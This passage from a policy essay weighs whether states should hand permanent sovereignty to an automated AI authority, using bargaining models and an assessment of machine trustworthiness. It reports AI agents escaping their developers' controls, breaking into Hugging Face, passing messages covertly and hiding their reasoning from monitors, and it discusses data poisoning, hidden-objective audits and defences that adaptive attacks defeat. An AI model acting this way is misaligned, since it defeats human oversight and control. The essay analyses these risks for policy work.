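A middle power that believes this forecast would no longer see independence as an option, so it would compare an automated authority with subordination to a patron. It might prefer the automated authority if that authority also bound the patron. But the forecast assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly determines power, and according to the forecast itself, outcomes become harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research.

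Middle powers also have less drastic ways to reduce their dependence. Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, recommends that they specialise in a sector that stands between AI progress and its practical effects, and use it as leverage. AI Frontiers gives the example of the chip supply chain, which runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and also suggests hosting data centres that American companies need. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for developing AI jointly. Independence would be expensive. Meta alone plans to invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises Leicht's view that pursuing AI sovereignty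 is a miscalibrated reflex that leaves these states on a "permanent periphery". But states that don't build everything at home can use a treaty or contract to guarantee access, and neither requires a permanent transfer of power.

### Weapons in private hands

Torres's argument for a supersingleton begins with states losing control of force as destructive technology spreads. Every state faces this loss, even one with no foreign enemies. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) states the idea more precisely. Its hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

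Bostrom defines both of the unfamiliar terms. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features: states have a limited capacity to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has a limited capacity to solve global problems together, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. A world could be vulnerable in several ways:

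- **Type-1:** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that some individual or small group will almost certainly cause devastation with it.
- **Type-2a:** powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, for instance because whoever strikes first is safe.
- **Type-2b:** very many actors have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastation.
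- **Type-0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause devastation by accident when they discover it.

Private weapons of mass destruction are a Type-1 vulnerability in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He considers very effective preventive policing as a remedy, which could mean surveillance of everyone. Attackers could avoid one state's police by preparing in a neighbouring country, so some form of global governance might also be necessary. The hypothesis does not require a machine to police or govern, nor does it require the arrangement to be irrevocable. It is also conditional, so a person can accept it and still doubt that such a technology is near.

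Recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide some evidence about how fast capabilities spread. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but the previous model had scored 33, so the precaution removed about a sixth of the gain between the two models. Moonshot has since published the weights, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they do that.

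A model's hacking score is only weak evidence that it could help someone kill 15 per cent of humanity. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, and the test doesn't measure whether a small group could make and release a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues believe attackers have a strong advantage both in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Fearon doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence, but expects the spread of weapons of mass destruction to be among its most worrying effects. The most important evidence for a government would be a series of serious attacks, or attacks that narrowly failed, that well-equipped police could not have prevented.

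Before that point, states can restrict the ingredients. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and giving AI companies incentives to detect and block malicious use of their systems. Fearon thinks the United States and China share an interest in such controls but expects the technology's civilian uses to make them extremely difficult. Partly successful controls would still help, because each additional step a would-be attacker must get past also gives the police another chance to intervene.

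### Losing control of AI at home

A government could also lose power to AI systems operating on its own territory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes: institutions gradually come to depend on automated decisions, someone deliberately releases a harmful system, or very fast AI research escapes its developers' control by accident. The government and its people would suffer first, but its neighbours could suffer too and might press for an outside authority.

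Agents have already escaped the limits their developers set, notably in the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. An escape by itself does not show that a state has lost control. There would be stronger evidence if a government ordered a system to stop and could not enforce the order, or could no longer run its essential services without a system it distrusted. By this measure, the June order showed that the US government was firmly in control of Anthropic, since the company disabled two models the same day.

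Mackenzie Arnold of the research institute LawAI responded to the recent failures by calling for mandatory incident reporting, more visibility into how companies use AI internally and a government ready to respond. These are ordinary domestic powers, and a government could also refuse to allow the riskiest research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control.

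A handover is an odd remedy for this loss, because a government that cannot control its existing AI would be putting a more powerful system in charge without the skill to control it. This would be reasonable only if the new authority were much easier to control than the systems it was meant to restrain, for example because it had a narrow task and a simpler design.

### What international lawyers stand to lose

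International lawyers would help draft any grant of sovereignty and advise governments on whether to accept it, and they have a stake in the decision. In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), Matthijs Maas, a co-author of the treaty-following proposal, describes three ways AI could affect their field. AI could develop international law by forcing lawyers to adapt it to new situations, displace it by automating the work, or destroy it by giving states the means and motive to ignore it.

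Maas (2021), in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, divides displacement further. Machines could create rules and settle disputes, machines could monitor and enforce rules made by people, or technical controls on behaviour could replace law altogether. The last possibility threatens lawyers most, because if a chip cannot run a forbidden job, nobody breaches the rule and there is no case in which to argue about its meaning.

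Automated enforcement alone could help lawyers. International law has always had trouble making powerful states comply, and treaty drafters have more influence when a machine is certain to carry out their text than when governments might ignore it. Under treaty-following AI, arbitrators could still correct the agents' readings. Under an AI Nanny, or an institution that consults a stored mind on every new case, judges would have nothing left to decide, and an irrevocable grant would also leave no amendments to negotiate. Lawyers would therefore tend to gain if people still interpret the rules, but lose if the machine does. Maas's list of roles for AI is similarly mixed, ranging from a "cure" for conflicts between bodies of law to an "asymmetric weapon" that may help to erode the legal order.

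International lawyers are already trying to claim a larger role in governing AI. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats technology leaders' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. When official talks on cyberspace stalled, Harold Koh and other experts formed the Oxford Process rather than wait for governments. Its statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations each gained more than 100 signatures from leaders in the field. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group also plans to address AI. Such statements work by persuading officials and judges, so they would have no one to persuade if a machine applied a fixed specification instead.

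Institutions have similar interests. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argue for an international AI agency, which would give existing diplomatic bodies a new role. A government should ask both advisers who oppose automated enforcement and those who welcome it what their own institutions would do under it, though none of this shows that self-interest determines anyone's legal advice.

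### Acting on a perceived loss

A government decides based on the loss it expects, which may differ greatly from the loss it faces. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines an argument with the premise that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Even if that expectation were false, it could lead China to sabotage a project or seek a binding deal.

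Governments can underestimate or overestimate the threat they face. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate the speed and scope of AI progress and are damaging their own positions as a result. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They also describe the opposite error. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence, yet Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If the US raced for fear that China was already doing so, it could persuade China to start.

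Even with good intelligence, most alarms about rival projects could be false. Suppose that one rival project in twenty would lead to a decisive advantage, and that an intelligence service raises the alarm over nine in ten of the dangerous projects but also over one in five of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 45 alarms would be right and 190 wrong. A government that heard an alarm would have roughly a one-in-five chance of facing the danger it feared. If it responded by permanently handing over its sovereignty, it could not reverse that decision if the alarm proved false.

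Some parties would benefit from exaggerating the danger. A company could use fear of a rival country to argue against regulation, and a state could frighten its neighbours into an alliance. AI might also distort the evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions about an adversary's intentions and capabilities. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the misaligned AIs propose the treaty that puts their successor in charge. A government should therefore be most suspicious when its evidence of an approaching loss comes from whoever would receive the power, or from systems that party built.

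Fearon gives another reason to insist on specific evidence. If a writer may assume that AI can do anything physics allows, then AI could pose unlimited threats that nobody could defend against. Almost any remedy would then look justified, including a permanent handover. But the same assumption would apply to the machine receiving the power, so nobody could have good grounds for trusting it.

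## Work out whether the trade would pay

A government with good evidence of an approaching loss still has to work out whether a handover would leave it better off. It could instead keep competing or reach an ordinary agreement with its rivals. Wars and arms races are wasteful, so governments that expect one have a shared interest in settling first. They need a permanent enforcer only for agreements they could not otherwise keep.

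### Why a bargain that suits both sides can fail

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, because war is destructive, under broad conditions some peaceful settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational governments may still fail to reach it for two main reasons. To get better terms, each side may misrepresent its strength or resolve. The two sides may also be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, a problem that a fast shift in power can cause even when each has all the information it needs about the other.

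Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of them. Today each has an even chance of winning the territory, so fighting is worth an average of 40 a year to each. Both would do better with a split of 45 for the declining state and 55 for the rising one. But by next year the rising state's chance of winning will be 80 per cent, and fighting will be worth 64 a year to it. It will then have no reason to accept less than 64, so the declining state can expect to keep at most 36. Since 40 is more than 36, the declining state attacks now. The rising state could offer it the whole yield for the current year. That would give the declining state 60 units more than fighting would this year, but 4 fewer in every later year, so a government that looks more than 15 years ahead would refuse.

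The declining state in this example attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. It doesn't expect an invasion, and neither government has misjudged the other or wants conquest for its own sake. Fearon sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise, so it was not worth proposing. Fearon doubts that Germany's fear alone caused the war, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

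Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each side could secure for itself by fighting, B the total value they have to share, and δ the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the growth in the first state's power from one period to the next, and the right side is the surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, if the states care almost as much about next year as about this one, power shifts by 24 units a year and peace saves only 20. If the rising state's chance of winning had grown to 70 per cent instead of 80, the shift would have been 16 and peace would have held. Powell shows that the same condition explains attacks by a state that gains from striking first, and wars over territory that is a source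 of strength.

An AI project that speeds up its own research could shift power faster than anything in Fearon's historical cases. But Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of a preventive war over artificial general intelligence to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on the technology than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, the leading state may also have a commitment problem, because its relative power declines once its rivals begin to catch up.

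### What an enforcer would change

Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. They could leave each other alone if the town had an effective sheriff. Without one, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because a man who has been shot cannot retaliate later.

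Powell uses binding arbitration as a comparison. Two companies in a contract dispute will prefer an arbitrator to a court if their chances are about the same and the costs are lower, but only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling. In the example of the shared territory, an enforcer that could hold the rising state to 55 units would save both sides from war. The best argument for an irrevocable grant is that the enforcer must still be able to do this next year, when the rising state is stronger and wants it gone.

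The enforcer has to keep its side of the bargain too. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems are especially likely between people and artificial general intelligence. A handover would shift a great deal of power from the states to the machine, and the states would have to rely on its behaviour after they could no longer resist it. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the advantage to demand more, and a destructive war followed.

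Transferring power in small steps, as in the staged replacement of both sides' machines in *AI 2027*, reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over strategic land. If each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the weaker state never fights, because each new demand leaves it just as well off conceding as fighting. War happens only if a single concession changes the odds abruptly. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the change must be at least 25 percentage points. A gradual handover is therefore less likely to provoke a war, but a state could surrender everything without reaching a step at which fighting would leave it better off.

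### Promises that make do without one

If a leading state could credibly promise not to abuse its lead, its rivals would have less need for an automated authority. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise. They assume that it might acquire AI powerful enough to "trample" its adversaries, which means threatening their survival as states, and that those adversaries might start a preventive war. They consider two approaches. A government sends a costly signal by making a sacrifice that reveals something about its intentions or changes its incentives. A foreclosure guarantee removes the option of trampling.

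The costly signals differ in when the government pays and whether keeping its word saves it money:

- **Tying hands:** the government makes a public promise and pays, mostly in reputation, only if it breaks it.
- **Sunk costs:** the government pays now, whatever it does later.
- **Installment costs:** the government pays later, again whatever it does.
- **Reducible costs:** the government pays now and recovers the money by keeping its promise.

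Sunk and installment costs cannot signal restraint here. An aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it expects to dominate afterwards. It will therefore accept these costs at least as readily, so accepting them does not distinguish the two. Tying hands can work in principle, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from dominance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

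Reducible costs look more promising because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States abused its power over others. But a dominant United States might be able to take the chips back by force.

Patell and Guest say ordinary promises are weak for two reasons. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or power changes those already there. In their model, an adversary that believes today's promise will still attack if the chance of such a change exceeds its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled.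 If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, a chance above one in five is enough, so even a sincere American president could fail to reassure Beijing.

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems because it would not depend on what a future government wanted. One version is to build AI systems that cannot design the relevant weapons, or that refuse to. Others would have to confirm that the known systems have this limit and that no secret systems exist. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The limit would have to pass from each generation of AI to the next. Patell and Guest warn that a method for locking in a machine's behaviour indefinitely could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

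Patell and Guest's most speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that disables American military data centres if it detects an American first strike. These come close to an automated authority over one state. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up its sovereignty in such a fundamental way today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

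They are more hopeful about partial reassurance. Adversaries do not know whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether America will gain it first, or whether America would use it to dominate them. A promise that shifts these beliefs a little may prevent a war, and it only has to last until the balance of power changes again.

### AI agents as commitment devices

Research on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems could help people and one another to cooperate, suggests another commitment device for states. A commitment device makes it hard to go back on a promise. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gives a simple example. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each submits a computer program that reads the other's code and then chooses whether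 to cheat. If both submit the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise cheat", both programs cooperate. Neither player gains by submitting anything else, because any change makes the other program cheat.

This agreement works without an outside enforcer, and the players do not have to expect to meet again. If two governments could show each other the code of the agents that control their weapons, they might get the benefit of an enforcer without giving one authority over them. Treaty-following AI has a similar purpose, and with both approaches it is hard to confirm what the other side is really running. Reading the code of a large AI model also reveals little about what it will do.

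Rendall and colleagues point out that states could also use commitment devices for coercive diplomacy. A state could instruct its agents to retaliate unless a neighbour gives way, then truthfully say that it cannot call them off. If two states did this to each other at the same time, they would have committed themselves to conflict. Patell and Guest similarly worry that once the United States can make binding commitments about its AI, adversaries may try to coerce it into unreasonable ones.

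### A worked comparison

A simple model helps to show when a permanent handover would beat racing. **The numbers in it are illustrations, and none of them is an estimate.** Give a value of 1 to winning the race and 0 to a catastrophe that ruins everyone. For a state that goes on racing, let c be the chance of that catastrophe, w its chance of winning if the catastrophe does not happen, and l the value of losing. Racing is then worth

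R = (1 − c)(w + (1 − w)l)

Let a be the chance that the authority works as intended, and s the value of a secure life under it. If the authority fails, the state gets 0, so the handover is worth a × s. The state should accept if a is greater than R/s.

Suppose that losing is worth 0.2 and a secure life under the authority is worth 0.6. Even if they disputed these figures, most governments would probably rank winning first, a safe life without full sovereignty second, and living at a victor's mercy last. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which each state would accept.

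| Chance of shared catastrophe | Laggard (w = 0.2) | Even rival (w = 0.5) | Leader (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.90 | Never accepts |
| c = 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

In the first entry, the race is worth 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.324 to the laggard, and 0.324 divided by 0.6 is 0.54. In the same row, the race is worth 0.756 to the leader, which is more than even a perfect authority could offer.

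A more dangerous race makes every state more willing to accept the trade. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find something similar in a game where two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. When the perceived downsides of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first, the countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

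The formula for racing is a special case of the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which sets the risk of catastrophe in a race at 15 per cent. That model compares racing with a pause, and in it the leader is more willing than its rival to stop. A leader that pauses along with its rival will probably still win later, but one that hands over its powers gives up the lead for good. Diplomats who have found a leading state open to a moratorium therefore shouldn't assume that it would consider an automated authority.

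### When to make the offer

Suppose two states know that one of them will pull ahead but cannot tell which. Each has an even chance of ending up with w = 0.8 or w = 0.2, so each values the race at 0.54 when c is 0.1. An authority with a 95 per cent chance of working is worth 0.57, so both would accept it. A year later, one of them is clearly in front. It now values the race at 0.756 and refuses, although the authority has not changed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly conjectures that moratoria are easier to sustain when states are less sure of their relative position.

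Uncertainty helps only if governments admit to it. If both states believe they are the leader, each puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and both refuse a handover, even though they cannot both be right. Fearon describes the same kind of disagreement before the Russo-Japanese war of 1904, when Russia rejected repeated Japanese offers because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump insisting that "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." On these numbers, a president who believes this has no reason to accept a handover unless the race also looks very dangerous. With s at 0.6, even a perfect authority appeals to the leader only if c is above about 0.29.

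Timing is also a problem because states are most willing to accept the authority before anyone knows who is ahead, when engineers have had the least time to test the machine. By the time a is high, the lead may be obvious. Governments could sign early and delay the grant until the machine passed agreed tests, but a state that had pulled ahead by then would have a strong incentive to dispute the results. That would recreate the commitment problem the authority was meant to solve.

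### The price of permanence

So far the comparison assumes that the grant is irrevocable. A revocable grant lets a state rescue something if the machine fails, but it also lets a partner walk out while the machine is working. Let q be the chance that a partner quits, d the chance of catching a failure in time, and r the value of what the state can then save. If a partner quits, the race resumes and is worth R. The revocable grant is worth

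(1 − q)(a × s + (1 − a) × d × r) + q × R

For the laggard from the safer race, R is 0.324. If a = 0.8, s = 0.6, d = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the irrevocable grant is worth 0.48. The revocable grant is worth 0.52 if nobody quits, because the right to withdraw adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. Each percentage point added to q, the chance that a partner quits, lowers that value by almost 0.002. The two grants are worth the same when q is about 0.2, and the irrevocable one is worth more only if q is higher.

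This break-even point depends heavily on how good the machine is. If a is 0.95, failure is unlikely, and irrevocability is better once q exceeds 0.04. If a is 0.6, irrevocability is better only when q exceeds 0.69. The worse the authority might be, the more instability a state should tolerate to keep the right to withdraw. The break-even point also depends on monitoring. If the state would catch nine failures in ten, q has to exceed 0.32. If it would catch none, the right to withdraw has no value, and any risk of quitting counts against keeping it.

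The formula favors revocable grants in one respect, because it treats a partner's departure as simply restarting the old race. A partner would more likely leave at a time that suited it, perhaps after preparing in secret. If that cut the value of the resumed race to 0.2, the break-even point would fall to about 0.13.

Governments might also let the parties withdraw collectively but not individually. Most of them would have to agree before anyone could shut the authority down. This would prevent a single state from leaving a working system to gain an advantage, while still letting the parties stop a failing one. Suppose this reduces q to 0.05 and, because the parties are slow to agree, d to 0.4. The grant would then be worth about 0.50, which is better than the irrevocable version. Patell and Guest identify the difficulty in a related case, where other states could vote to halt an automatic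 punishment. A dominant state might find a way to trigger the halt, but without a halt, a false alarm could become a disaster.

The 0.04 in the example is an option value, the value of being able to change course after learning more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should count the loss of this ability against any irreversible step. Their reasoning applies to the decision to sign as well as to the terms. Suppose the laggard thinks that a is either 0.95 or 0.45, with even odds, and that a year of testing would show which. Accepting now is worth 0.42. Waiting is worth 0.447 on average if the offer stands, because the laggard can then accept a good machine and race if the machine is bad. If the chance that the leader withdraws the offer in the meantime is more than about 22 per cent, the laggard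 does better to sign at once.

### Where the comparison is weakest

The model uses the same stakes for every state, but real stakes would differ widely. If nuclear weapons still protected a state without advanced AI, as Fearon argues in his chapter for Perry World House, losing the race might be worth 0.5 to a nuclear-armed state that fell behind. That state would demand a 90 per cent chance of success before accepting the automated authority. A state without such protection might value losing at zero and accept at 30 per cent. A leader that credibly promised restraint, so that its rivals could tolerate defeat, would therefore remove much of their reason to want an automated authority.

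The results also depend on valuing every failure at zero. Suppose instead that catastrophe and a failed authority both count as −1. With c at 0.1, the laggard's threshold rises from 0.54 to 0.77, while the even rival's stays at 0.9. As these outcomes get worse, winning and losing matter less, until every state's choice depends only on whether the authority is less likely to fail than the race is to end in catastrophe. For that to be true, a must exceed 0.9 when c is 0.1, and 0.6 when c is 0.4. A laggard that fears extinction more than defeat should therefore be harder to persuade than the table suggests, provided that a failed authority could also cause extinction.

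Rulers and their states value these outcomes differently. Powell models a faction that chooses war because victory would help it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. A ruler can reject a handover for the same reason. Suppose a ruler enjoys 80 per cent of the state's gains while in office and 20 per cent after losing office. For the laggard state above, the handover is worth 0.48 and the race 0.324. If the ruler has a 30 per cent chance of staying in office after the army is abolished and a 90 per cent chance of staying in office through the race, the handover is worth 0.18 to the ruler and the race 0.24, so the ruler refuses a deal that would benefit the country.

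A ruler can just as easily make the opposite mistake, accepting a handover that is bad for the state. An evenly matched rival should reject the same handover, because racing is worth 0.54 to it. But if the authority guarantees the ruler's position, while racing leaves only an even chance of keeping it, the handover is worth 0.38 to the ruler and racing 0.27. Anyone assessing a proposal should ask how it would affect the government recommending it.

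The model also leaves out the cost of staying armed. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An authority that let states disarm would save them this expense, so a government should subtract it from the value of racing.

Some people will object to putting a number on self-government. They may believe that no amount of security makes up for its permanent loss, or that the living have no right to trade it away on behalf of those born later. Arithmetic can't settle that objection, but it can clarify the choice before anyone has agreed on a value. With a at 0.8 and R at 0.324, a handover is worthwhile only if secure life under the authority is worth at least 0.405, or about two-fifths as much as winning. A parliament can debate whether that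 is true. Members who consider any such comparison illegitimate have a reason to vote against the grant whatever the other numbers are.

States might also be able to compromise over sovereignty, even if it seems like something a state either has or lacks. Fearon doubts that many international disputes are really indivisible, since governments can link issues or compensate each other. Powell adds that states could reach an agreement even over an indivisible prize, because two states could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them and avoid the losses of fighting. The difficulty would be making the loser accept the result.

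Partial deals are the most serious omission, since some could be better than both racing and a handover. A leader that refuses equal terms might accept unequal ones. With c at 0.1 and a at 0.95, an authority whose rules were worth 0.82 to the leader and 0.38 to the laggard would leave both better off than racing. Fearon points out that a rising state can also give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, as European powers did when they allowed one another compensating gains in territory. Today, the leader might hand over some of its chips or give access to its best models. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an option that needs no treaty, which is to make the American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict and avoid disruption to technological progress.

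Suppose the race is dangerous, with c at 0.4, and a limited agreement on safety and the treatment of the loser would reduce c to 0.1 and raise the value of losing to 0.5. Competing under that agreement would be worth 0.54 to the laggard, 0.675 to an even rival and 0.81 to the leader. All three would prefer this to an authority with an 80 per cent chance of working, which is worth 0.48, and all would keep their sovereignty. But the agreement might collapse. If that would return the laggard to the dangerous race, which is worth only 0.216 to it, the laggard should choose the agreement over the handover if the agreement has a better than about 81 per cent chance of holding.

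## Check whether the machine could be trusted with a permanent grant

Whether a handover beats racing depends heavily on the chance that the authority works. A state evenly matched with its rival in a fairly safe race might need that chance to exceed 90 per cent. To estimate it that high, a government would need good reason to believe five things: that the specification matches what the parties meant, that the system follows it, that no party hid an advantage in it, that it resists attack, and that it can handle cases nobody foresaw. If each had a 95 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the authority would have only about a 77 per cent chance of working. Reaching 90 per cent would require about 98 per cent confidence in each.

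Engineers do not yet have methods that could justify such figures. In other dangerous industries, operators write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" for AI and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The UK's AI Security Institute judges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems.

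### Writing the rules and getting the machine to follow them

Governments can test a specification before they sign it. Suppose a treaty bans preparing an attack, and a state moves missiles to its border for what it calls an exercise. Each delegation could separately write down how the treaty applies to this case and to thousands of others, then compare its answers with the machine's. Where the delegations disagree with each other, the text does not yet express what they meant. In a related test, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve leading models scenarios that force a choice between two values, and found more than 70,000 in which the models' behaviour diverged sharply. Such divergence often pointed to contradictions or gaps in the developers' specifications.

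Testing can find ambiguities but cannot show that none remain. Diplomats also leave some phrases vague on purpose, because neither side would sign a clear version. That is tolerable when the parties can renegotiate later, but under a permanent grant the machine alone would decide what those phrases mean.

A clear text is of little use unless the system follows it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the two main methods of training for this. In one, an evaluator, usually another AI, scores the model's actions against a specification and rewards the ones that fit. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. The other method builds on what the model learned from its original training text and steers it towards the well-behaved characters in that text. This method weakens when developers then train the model hard on very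 difficult goals, since the model can learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Pachocki reports progress and considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Laboratories can therefore show that a model usually follows its specification in situations like the ones they tested, but not that it would do so in a military crisis between the two founding states.

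Inspectors could instead try to read the machine's reasoning. Today's models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI avoids training on that text so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says reading this text is becoming a less reliable method because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, have become better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down.

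### Hidden advantages and outside attacks

A state that helped to build the authority could try to make it lenient towards its own submarines. To test whether auditors would notice this kind of tampering, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only converse with the model, without access to its internals or training data. So outside auditors can sometimes find a planted goal if they have access to a model's internals or training data, although an intelligence service would presumably hide one more carefully than researchers running an exercise.

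Checking the training data is hard because a saboteur needs to plant so little of it. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. An inspector who read a random one in every thousand documents would have about a 78 per cent chance of seeing none of the 250. Reading one in a hundred would cut this to 8 per cent, but the inspector would still have to recognise a planted document on sight. Anthropic plans to check a representative sample of the later-stage training data and rewards for its Claude models against their published constitution, looking for egregious inconsistencies that Claude itself can detect. This is a sensible way for a company to check for its own mistakes, but it would not satisfy a government that suspected the company or Claude.

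Rival governments would want their own people inside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is a small precedent. It gives four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) a secure place to work on site and sets rules for disputes and publication. A treaty would have to extend this access to experts from every party, including the parties with the most to gain from learning the machine's weaknesses.

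These weaknesses matter because defences for AI models tend to fail against a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. An authority over states would face opponents with national budgets and advanced AI of their own. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

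The authority would also need repairs to stay secure for decades. This complicates a permanent grant, because people who can install a repair can change the machine's goals the same way. If only the machine can make repairs, the parties have to trust it to change nothing else.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Pachocki says the fundamental challenge of alignment is generalisation, which is whether a model keeps the values it learned in training when it faces situations unlike any it was trained on. He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

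The break-in at Hugging Face shows how this can go wrong. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), recounts OpenAI's own reports of it. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own research systems. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another left messages in a shared software service. According to Pachocki, the agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of the values they had learned elsewhere. An enforcer might likewise refuse to bomb a city but cut off its water, because nobody had tested whether it would.

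A permanent authority would keep encountering cases that its designers could not have tested it on, such as those involving weapons that nobody has invented yet or states that do not yet exist.

### The pause of September 2026

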